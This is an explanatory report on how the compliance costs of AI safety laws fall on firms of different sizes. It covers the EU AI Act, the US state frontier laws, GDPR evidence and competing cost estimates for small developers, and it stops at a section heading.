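# How the cost of AI safety rules falls on startups, academic labs and open-weight developers

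## Who develops AI models and what safety rules require of them

AI safety rules are laws that require AI developers to look for dangers in what they build, reduce them, and report what they found to a regulator or the public. The main ones date from 2024 and later. Compliance costs money because developers need engineers to run tests, lawyers to draft documents and security staff to guard servers, and because products may launch later than planned. Critics often object that a giant company can absorb the expense, while a start-up, a university group or a developer that gives its models away cannot. Whether that is true depends on the developer and the rule, and public debate often overlooks differences in both.

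### The developers

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training the program on data. The weights of a closed model stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed host, and people use the model through that service. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Large and small developers, as measured by staff and revenue, release both kinds of model.

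The best-known AI developers are large companies. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says "frontier developer", a term for companies building the most capable current models, usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It adds Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to the list. Anthropic is a closed developer, which means it sells access to its Claude models but keeps their weights private. Nvidia, an open-weight developer, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and earns most of its money from chips.

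Inception, a small Californian start-up, sells access to its closed Mercury language models, while Arcee AI, another small American start-up, publishes the weights of its Trinity models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, releases the training data and code of its OLMo models along with the weights, so that other researchers can repeat the work. Nous Research, a downstream modifier, made its Hermes 4 models by further training Meta's Llama weights, so it did not pay for the original training.

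These labels overlap. Nous publishes weights of its own, and Google keeps its Gemini models closed while releasing the smaller Gemma family for download.

### Rules on products and rules on models

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) complains that calls for AI regulation conflate the domestic use of AI systems with the development of ever more capable ones. He thinks regulating use is feasible and already under way, but he sees structural obstacles to regulating development. Arguments about the cost of regulation need to make the same distinction.

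The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both kinds of rule, and one part concerns products. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists uses that make a product a high-risk system, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and technical documents, design for human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment before sale. The classification hardly depends on how powerful the model is, so a company of fifteen people that sells CV-sorting software has a high-risk system even if the model is tiny.

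The other group of rules applies to the models themselves, regardless of how people later use them. It includes the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models and the frontier laws of three American states: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The state laws address catastrophic risk, which all three define narrowly as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws cover only developers that train models with an enormous amount of computation (more than 10^26 FLOP), and most duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in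 revenue.

The CV-sorting company has no duties under the state laws. The cost of certifying its product therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of complying with SB 53, and SB 53's lighter requirements for small firms do not reduce its costs.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI law should apply to large companies, identified for instance by their yearly research spending, because risk comes from a company's practices as well as its models. One such practice is how it protects its algorithmic secrets. The three state laws partly take this approach through their revenue test.

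### What the rules require

Laura Caroli's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis that covers developments up to June 2026, compares nine frameworks for frontier models. Six are US state bills, and the others are the EU's code of practice, voluntary commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. Four duties appear in all nine: assess a model's risks, take measures against them, write a safety framework, and publish it.

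A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will decide whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if it is. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to cover ten topics, from the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous to the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and tests but must then comply with its own framework, so a cautious company can bind itself to more work than a careless one. A developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

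Risk assessment and testing go further in Europe. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to meet these duties, covers the risks on the American list as well as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so each model needs more kinds of test.

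Documentation requirements range from trivial to heavy. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model, however small, must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy, though the requirements are lighter for open models. California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, but the basic report needs little more than a contact address, the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A competent employee could write it in a day. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

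Securing model weights means preventing thieves and disloyal staff from copying or altering them. California's framework duty refers to *unreleased* weights, an important qualifier for developers who intend to publish theirs.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, New York and Illinois give 72 hours, and all three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The European code sets deadlines of 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. The definition of an incident is less settled, and a large company can keep lawyers on hand to work out what it must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and suggests that doubt about the scope of the European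 duty may be part of the reason.

The outside audit is the newest duty and the most contested. Legislators put third-party checks into drafts of both the California and New York laws but removed them from the final versions. Illinois kept its version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before signature, requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year who has no financial interest in the company, and to give that auditor the unredacted documents. The developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor judges whether the company complied with the law rather than testing the model, which probably makes the work cheaper. The European code calls for outside evaluation of models, but a provider may skip it if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if the provider cannot find suitable experts.

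Auditors may be hard to find in Illinois too. In a 2026 note to clients, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expects a small pool of candidates at first, since ordinary auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

Requirements to control a model after release have had the least success. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, along with any copies and modified versions still under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and Caroli found no such provision in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. In the EU, makers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, but that duty applies to products and is familiar from other industries.

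### What binds now and what is only proposed

Much of the argument about cost concerns duties that nobody yet has to perform. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Product rules for AI in listed sensitive uses | Enacted; main duties postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
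| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation for most models, risk duties for the most capable | Binding since August 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Transparency law for frontier developers | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar law with faster incident reports and a new oversight office | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar law with a yearly outside audit | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
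| FRONTIER Act | US House bill with licensed outside verifiers | Proposed |
| Senate draft | Duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models | Proposed |
| Michigan HB 4668, Massachusetts S. 2630 | State frontier bills | Proposed |

Of the three state frontier AI laws, only California's is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws copy most of its definitions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws as apparently coordinated, with each state adding to a common base. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an emerging patchwork. The first description seems more accurate for the duties themselves, and Latham & Watkins tell clients that a compliance programme built for California and New York will need only modest changes for Illinois until 2028. New York's requirements may still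 diverge, because the RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. In the same month, however, the federal government used export controls to bar non-citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, so developers can face binding limits on release even without a safety statute.

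The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, describes transparency and incident reports much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Coverage depends on research spending. According to a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, this lets "smaller innovators" get on with building technology, but nobody can test that sponsor's claim before the bill takes effect.

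A Senate draft goes further and would let the federal government block unsafe models. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that negotiators also want the bill to override state AI laws, which would cancel some of the rules in the table above. A third proposal exists only as an outline, which its House sponsors announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

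### Who is obliged and who pays

Economists use *incidence* to mean who ends up bearing a cost, who may not be the person legally required to pay it. The idea comes from the study of taxes. For example, a shop pays sales tax to the state, but if it raises its prices by the full amount of the tax, its customers bear the cost.

For a variable compliance cost, one that grows with sales or usage, there is a standard formula. Suppose a rule adds a cost *c* to every unit that a competitive industry sells. The price then rises by roughly

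*c* × *S* / (*S* + *D*),

where *S* is the percentage by which sellers expand supply when the price rises by one per cent, and *D* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, buyers bear three quarters of the cost. If buyers can easily go elsewhere, so that *D* is 3 and *S* is 1, they bear one quarter and the sellers bear the rest. Which side the law names makes no difference to the result.

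The AI market differs greatly from the textbook one. A few companies dominate the frontier, and many compliance costs are fixed, so they do not enter the price of each unit as the formula assumes. When a rule exempts some sellers, the covered ones also find it harder to raise prices, because customers can switch to an exempt rival. The formula is still a useful reminder that the parties a rule binds may not be the ones who bear its cost.

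Rules for model developers can also raise costs for companies that use their models, and vice versa. The frontier laws apply only to developers, but a start-up that builds on a closed model may pay part of the compliance cost through higher access prices. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use also burden model developers, because companies that face compliance costs for using AI will adopt less of it. This effect is plausible, but they only predict it and do not measure its size.

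Open-weight developers can't recover the cost of safety rules by raising the price of a model that is free to download. Nvidia can recover it from chip sales, and a firm that also sells hosting can recover some of it there, but a non-profit has to take the money from its research budget. If a developer responds by not releasing a model, the loss falls on the downstream modifiers and academics who would have used it, and it won't show up in any company's accounts.

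California's legislature found, in the text of SB 53, that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks. Caroli's comparison also suggests that the laws follow existing practice, since the modest bills that mirrored it passed and the most demanding ones failed. A good part of an established frontier company's spending under these laws therefore predates them, and only the additional spending is a cost of the rules. For a firm that crosses the threshold for the first time with no framework or safety staff, nearly all of the spending would be new.

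## Why the same rule can cost a small firm more

A compliance bill of a given size takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's, which is the usual reason for thinking that safety rules favour big companies. It is harder to establish whether small firms actually fare worse. AI rules are too new to have produced much evidence, so the best evidence comes from European privacy law and American payroll data.

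### The arithmetic

Let *F* be a firm's fixed compliance cost per year, *v* its variable compliance cost as a share of revenue, and *R* its yearly revenue. The burden, meaning compliance spending as a share of revenue, is

*F*/*R* + *v*.

Only the first term depends on the size of the firm. If the firm's profit margin before compliance is *m*, it earns *mR* and spends *F* + *vR* on compliance, so it breaks even at a revenue of

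*R*\* = *F* / (*m* − *v*).

When *v* is as large as *m*, no firm breaks even at any size.

As an invented example, suppose a rule costs each firm €400,000 a year plus 2% of revenue, and firms earn 15% of revenue before compliance costs. After the 2% charge, a firm has 13% of revenue left to cover the fixed €400,000, so it needs about €3.1 million in annual revenue to break even (€400,000 / 0.13).

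| Yearly revenue | Profit before compliance | Burden | Profit after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €300,000 | 22% | −€140,000 |
| €5 million | €750,000 | 10% | €250,000 |
| €50 million | €7.5 million | 2.8% | €6.1 million |
| €5 billion | €750 million | 2.01% | €649.6 million |

The €5 million firm loses two thirds of its profit, while the €5 billion firm loses about 13%, nearly all of it to the variable part of the compliance cost.

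The formula assumes that every firm has the same margin, but many start-ups have no profit or even revenue. They pay for compliance out of their investors' money, and a €400,000 bill would take a fifth of a €2 million funding round. *F* may also be higher for a firm doing the work for the first time. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a large firm can afford a compliance team, while a small one must pay consultants or spend time learning the job. The paper uses this to argue for taxing AI instead, since every firm already knows how to file a tax return.

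A small firm's disadvantage also depends heavily on whether the cost is fixed per company or per product. A developer writes one safety framework for the whole company, but a maker of high-risk systems needs a conformity assessment for each system. A company with fifty products that each earn €5 million has revenue of €250 million. If the paperwork for each product costs €400,000, the company's fixed compliance costs are 8% of revenue, the same as for a firm with only one such product. The large company's advantage then lies in its best-selling products, and it has the same reason as a small firm to drop those that sell poorly.

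Fixed penalties work in a similar way. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) analyse a fixed penalty for developers whose models aren't open enough to be exempt. They find that it takes a larger penalty to get a developer to open a more capable model. If the penalty is too small, the developer keeps the model closed and treats the penalty as a business expense. They suggest scaling the penalty to the model's performance or running costs.

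### When a large firm gains from a rule that costs it money

A rule that costs every firm money can still leave some firms richer. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares imposing higher costs on rivals with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out a smaller one and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require the large firm to take a loss first, because the rival cuts its output straight away and the market price rises. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

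In one economic model, a large firm competes with a group of small firms that take the market price as given. The large firm serves whatever demand the small firms leave. When a rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, they supply less, and the large firm can sell the same quantity at a higher price. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

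The size of the price rise follows from a version of the incidence formula given earlier. If the rule adds *k* to the small firms' cost per unit and they hold a share *g* of the market, the price at which the large firm can sell its old output rises by roughly

*k* × *gS* / (*gS* + *D*),

where *S* is now the supply response of the small firms alone and *D* is still the response of buyers. Take *k* = €10, *g* = 40%, *S* = 3 and *D* = 0.5. The price rises by about €7, so the large firm profits from the rule as long as its own costs rise by less than €7 a unit. If buyers are much readier to leave, with *D* = 3, the price rises by less than €3 and the large firm has less to gain.

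This formula, like the incidence formula, leaves out fixed costs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that a fixed cost common to all suppliers does not affect their choices unless it is large enough to change which suppliers take part in the market. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from such a change even if its own fixed costs rise as much as its rivals' or more.

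Suppose three firms in a market each earn €0.9 million before fixed costs. With only two firms, each would earn €1.6 million. (A standard model of competition produces this ratio.) Fixed costs are €0.6 million, so each of the three firms makes €0.3 million. A new rule then raises fixed costs to €0.9 million, which leaves all three with no profit, and one firm leaves the market. The remaining two now make €0.7 million each, more than double what they made before. Either one would still make more than it did before the rule if the rule raised its own fixed costs to €1.2 million.

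The firm that wanted the rule gains only if some other firms leave the market and it stays. If none leave, they all pay more and none benefits. Hviid and Olczak cite earlier research on an example from the 1970s, when American makers of brand-name drugs lobbied for rules that would disadvantage producers of generics.

An AI company that supports regulation may sincerely favour a rule that also happens to benefit it, so none of this proves that it wants to hurt its rivals. The scope of the rule is better evidence than guesses about motive. The state frontier laws exempt small developers from most duties, so a large developer that backs them mainly raises its own costs and those of its largest competitors. The EU's product rules fit the theory better because they also cover the fifteen-person company selling CV-sorting software.

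### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to any firm that processes the personal data of EU residents, wherever the firm is. Fines can reach 4% of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. For a firm with €5 million in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is four times that revenue, although regulators rarely fined anyone early on.

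Average costs seem to have been modest. The review *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites estimates that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% and production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. It describes the finding that small firms bore the cost as the robust one. The three best-known studies support that finding to different degrees.

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared technology venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere from 2014 to 2019. EU and US deals had followed similar trends before the EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). After the law took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US. The fall was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher.

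A fixed cost that is hardest on young firms would produce this pattern, but so would uncertainty about how regulators would apply the law. Jia and colleagues also found that deals with investors from outside the EU fell by 22.2%, against 12.1% for deals with investors from the start-up's own country. A start-up's compliance bill does not depend on where its investors live, so the gap suggests that part of the decline came from investors' unfamiliarity with European regulators. The comparison with the US may also exaggerate the loss, because an investor who moves a deal from Berlin to Boston lowers the EU total and raises the US one.

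A later study rules out another explanation, that European start-ups were simply having a bad year. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that rely heavily on data with those that do not, within both regions. In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

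Market shares also moved towards large firms, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, posing as a user in France, and recorded which outside vendors each site used for advertising, audience measurement and similar services. One week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors, and they tended to keep the big ones. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's.

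Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all market shares and runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, which is still very low, and in advertising it rose by 25%. It would have fallen without Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall index had returned to 146, though advertising remained 6% more concentrated than before. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed 110,000 websites over 18 months and also found that concentration rose and most vendors lost share.

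These results are weak evidence of how much vendors spent on compliance. The vendors' customers, the websites, chose which vendors to keep. Johnson and colleagues suggest they may have kept large vendors because those offered a better product or a lower legal risk. A small vendor could have lost business this way even if compliance had cost it nothing.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million mobile apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%. In their model, much as in the break-even formula, a developer launches an app only if its expected revenue exceeds a fixed development cost, and the law raised that cost and lowered the revenue. The average app launched afterwards had more users, as one would expect if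 the break-even point had risen. But the number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as entry overall, so the law also kept out apps that would have become popular.

The figure for exits is doubtful. According to a reply from the University of Oxford (2022), Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and more than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March, two months before the law took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store, where the same law applied, fell by only about a tenth over the following quarters, continuing much the same decline as before.

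The figure for entry is more reliable, because Janßen and colleagues show that entry also halved on Apple's store, where Google's cleanup of its own store can't be the cause. But the law covered apps worldwide, so they had no unaffected group to compare with, and something else may have slowed entry on both stores. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. These answers confirm the effect but suggest that it is smaller than the headline numbers. The survey also missed developers who had given up.

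### Why the burden does not simply fall with size

American payroll data show that the smallest firms don't carry the heaviest compliance burden, as they would if fixed costs were the only factor. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation, then used a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on such tasks. On the paper's narrowest definition, the average share is 1.34%.

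The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declines. In the version published later, Trebbi and Zhang estimate that the burden on firms at the peak is 47% higher than on the smallest firms and 18% higher than on the largest, so the largest firms spend a share about 25% higher than the smallest.

The main reason for the rise seems to be that lawmakers exempt small firms from many rules. Trebbi and colleagues tested this using the fact that changes at each federal agency affect some firms more than others, and found that requirements do increase with firm size. Beyond 500 employees, fixed costs become the main factor, because large firms hand compliance work to specialists who serve the whole company. In the formula, *F* is small for a tiny firm, jumps as the firm outgrows its exemptions, and then shrinks relative to revenue.

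The study is weaker on what it costs to start a firm. It does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, and it leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance spending in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. But those are averages, and a ten-person firm with no lawyer on staff probably spends a much larger share on outside advisers. The payroll data also omit firms that never opened because of regulation. All these gaps make small firms look less burdened than they are, so the left side of the true curve is probably flatter than that of the published one.

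Exemptions are one of several reasons a rule may not cost a small firm more. Another is that some duties grow with the risk a firm creates. If a rule requires more testing for each additional model or more reporting for each incident, much of the cost behaves like *v* and grows with the firm.

Regulators may also leave small firms alone. Trebbi and colleagues found no sign that differences in enforcement explain their curve, but in the privacy case regulators did start with the largest firms. France's first fines over website tracking, in December 2020, were €100 million for Google and €35 million for Amazon. The newspaper site Le Figaro paid €50,000 the following year. A small firm that expects no inspection can spend less on compliance, but it then risks a fine it can't afford.

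Buying compliance from a supplier is a more legitimate way to reduce the burden. The supplier writes the software once and spreads the cost over many customers, so a small firm can pay for a subscription instead of hiring someone to do the work. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled in the seven months after the GDPR took effect, but from only about two vendors per hundred sites. Sites that adopted such a tool went back to using more vendors, but this explained less than 2% of the overall recovery in vendor use. Cheaper safety tools could matter more for AI.

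Rules can help small firms if they make customers more willing to trust an unknown supplier. A hospital that would hesitate to buy diagnostic software from a start-up may feel safer if the product has passed a required assessment, whereas a famous company needs the certificate less. The opposite seems to have happened with web vendors, where websites chose well-known companies for safety, possibly because they had no easy way to check whether a small vendor obeyed the law. A required assessment that buyers can see and believe might work better, but none of these studies tested that.

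### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The privacy studies probably overstate the effect of a safety rule alone. The GDPR raised costs and also restricted the use of personal data, which many of the affected firms depended on. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A duty to test or document a model takes nothing comparable away from the developer, unless the test delays or blocks a release. Jia and colleagues warn against generalizing to other laws, and most of their evidence covers the first year, when nobody knew how strictly regulators would act.

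That early uncertainty may be more relevant to AI than the compliance costs are. Investors in AI start-ups also face new duties, untested regulators and, in Europe, deadlines that have already moved. If uncertainty rather than compliance costs caused much of the fall in venture deals, clear guidance could help young AI firms as much as a lighter rule would.

Payroll data leave out computing time, which can be a large part of the cost of testing an AI model. Trebbi and colleagues added equipment costs in a separate estimate and found the same hump at a level about 20% higher, but their data end in 2014, before any of these rules existed.

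The GDPR evidence is a closer match for the EU's high-risk rules, while the payroll curve, which reflects exemptions for small firms, is a closer match for the American frontier laws. Those laws are probably hardest on a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue, because it has all the duties of a company many times its size but no compliance department yet.

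## Estimates of what AI rules cost a small firm

Estimates of what AI rules cost a small firm range from about €6,000 to about €4 million. They differ mostly because some cover one risk assessment, while others cover one product, a company-wide management system, or everything a firm sells. Nearly all the European figures come from one 2021 study of a draft law. Those figures are still forecasts because makers of high-risk systems don't have to meet the main duties until December 2027.

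### The cost of one high-risk system

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cost of five duties that the European Commission was then considering for high-risk systems. The duties concerned training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The Commission paid for the study to support its proposal for the AI Act. CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, led the work with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

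Renda and colleagues used the standard cost model, which governments use to measure paperwork. Analysts list the tasks that a duty creates, use a German government table to find how many minutes each task takes, and multiply the total time by an hourly wage. The five duties came to 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Renda and colleagues then added €500 for data, €5,000 for security tests and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, for a total of €29,277.

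The estimate of €170,000 for developing an average AI system is based on price guides on AI service firms' websites. Dividing €29,277 by €170,000 gives 17.2%, the source of the widely quoted 17% figure.

The percentage depends heavily on the system's development cost. The same €29,277 would be 34% of an €85,000 system and less than 2% of one that cost €1.7 million. Renda and colleagues kept the percentage constant by assuming that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs, so a €340,000 system costs twice as much to make compliant as a €170,000 one. This assumes that none of the compliance cost is fixed and that small and large firms spend the same share of development costs on it, so the 17% figure can't show whether small firms fare worse.

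The estimate also depends on the assumed wage. Experts at the study's workshop said €32 an hour was too low, and Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, repeated the objection. Renda and colleagues kept the figure because it was the EU average for the sector. Doubling the wage would raise the cost to about €53,000, or 31% of the same €170,000 system.

Another adjustment lowers the estimate to account for work that firms already do. A competent developer checks whether its product is accurate even if no law requires it. Renda and colleagues assumed that existing practice could cover at most half of the cost, though that cap is a guess, and that the saving would be largest in the industries that use the most data. This brought the average down to €18,629 per system, or 11%, by 2025.

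The study is also unclear about how often a firm pays the €29,277. It describes the sum as an annual cost but divides it by a one-time development cost, and its projections for the whole economy count it once per new system. Paying it every year for five years would add 86% to the development cost.

Renda and colleagues estimated that certification by an outside examiner would add between €16,800 and €23,000 per product, based on the hourly rates of firms that certify medical devices. For comparison, actual costs were about €25,000 for laptops, €25,000 to €31,000 for lifts and €40,000 for a Dutch security certificate. But experts told the researchers that certifiers seldom examine software this way, because they can't test it exhaustively and fear liability for a missed defect. The study's totals for the European economy nevertheless assume that every system undergoes such an examination.

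### The cost of a quality management system

The alternative is to certify the company's procedures. A quality management system is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products, with named people responsible for each step. The AI Act requires every maker of a high-risk system to have one.

Renda and colleagues based their estimate mainly on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health-software expert at Philips. Cobbaert described a company with 100 employees bringing one medical device to market. A company starting from nothing would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to set up the system and certify one product, then €71,400 a year to maintain it. Most of the yearly cost is the salary of one full-time employee. A company that already had such a system would pay between €117,750 and €174,800 to upgrade it and certify the product. Six of the 11 people who answered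 a workshop survey judged these figures the most realistic.

For smaller companies, the study treats about half of the set-up cost and all of the yearly cost as fixed. A company with 50 employees and no existing system would pay between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year. The same formula gives about €182,000 to €260,000 for the fifteen-person company that sells CV-sorting software, or at least €12,000 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 at the company with 100 staff. Unlike the 17% figure, this estimate shows a heavier burden on small firms, but it relies on an assumed split between fixed and variable costs.

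The final AI Act lets makers of hiring software assess their own products instead of paying an outside certifier. Without the audit and review fees, the cost for the fifteen-person company falls to between €134,000 and €191,000.

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff considered it misleading to count this cost, on the grounds that most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up selling hiring software, and Renda and colleagues expected small firms to be less likely to have such a system.

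### The €31 billion and €400,000 figures

Three months after the study came out, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used it to produce two much more alarming estimates. Mueller (2021), *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Mueller's accompanying announcement, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. The announcement names no funder. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, which criticizes both sides' figures, calls the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist".

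The €31 billion matches one of the study's projections, which adds up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025. It assumes that the law covers every AI system and that no firm already does any of the required work. The study's projection for high-risk systems alone, which allows for work firms already do, adds up to €2.4 billion. The researchers called the larger figure a gross exaggeration in their reply, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

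They were right about the main error. Most of the thirteenfold gap comes from their assumption that 10% of AI systems are high-risk, the middle of the Commission's range of 5% to 15%. Mueller argued that over a third of the economy was high-risk, but that figure counts whole sectors such as education, where the law covers only particular uses such as grading students. Even if 35% of AI spending were high-risk, the €31 billion estimate would fall to about €11 billion.

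But the €2.4 billion in the reply leaves out certification. The study's five-year total with certification is €4.4 billion, which assumes the cheap product-by-product examination that experts thought unrealistic.

The €400,000 figure is more defensible than the reply suggests. The study itself adds the top set-up cost to the yearly cost and gives €401,450 as the highest first-year cost for a company with 100 employees. CEPS wrote that Mueller had probably just done the same sum. Mueller's mistake was to present an extreme case as typical. The figure applies to a company that has no quality management system, makes a complex product and is in its first year.

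Mueller calculated that the cost would take 40% of the profits of a business with €10 million in turnover, which implies profits of about €1 million. In later years the cost would be €71,400, or about 7% of the same profits. The announcement also describes the firm as one that "deploys" a high-risk system, but the duty to have a quality management system falls on the maker. A firm that buys certified hiring software doesn't need one. By 2022, Voss had written that a quality management system costs "at least" €400,000, although that figure was originally the upper limit.

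The sources of more recent totals are hard to trace. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. That figure equals the CEPS study's upper projection of global compliance costs in 2025 and may come from it. If so, the corresponding figure for the EU would be €726 million a year.

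### A modelled firm with 150 employees

In 2022 the Italian consultancy Intellera modelled what the law would cost an AI maker with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and about €3.4 million in research and development spending. Its paper, *The AI Act*, by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, gives four very different estimates.

Pellegrino and colleagues first divide all of the company's revenue by €170,000, as if it built about 136 high-risk systems a year, and assign a cost of €29,277 to each. The total is nearly €4 million, or 17.3% of revenue, which is the CEPS percentage applied to the whole company plus one certification fee. They thought few small firms could afford this and considered the method misleading, since revenue also pays for customer service and other things largely unrelated to compliance. Using research and development spending instead of revenue cuts the estimate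 to €610,947, or 2.7% of revenue.

They preferred a third calculation, which gives €301,200 a year, or 1.3% of revenue. It adds three items:

| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software for governing data and AI, and a quality management system | €146,400 | Market prices, expert advice and the CEPS study |
| Compliance work | €138,000 | 4% of research and development spending |
| Certification | €16,800 | The CEPS study |

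The 4% is the midpoint of a range from 2% to 6%, so the total could be between about €232,000 and €370,000. The software item includes €71,400 for the quality management system, but in the CEPS study that sum pays for an employee and a yearly audit, not a software subscription. The calculation also leaves out the one-time setup cost, which was most of the first-year bill in Cobbaert's example.

The lowest estimate, €229,444, assumes that publicly funded innovation hubs do some of the work for free. None of the four estimates includes the cost of a risk management system, which the AI Act requires. The CEPS study was written before the proposal was final and did not estimate that cost.

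### How the 17% figure reached American readers

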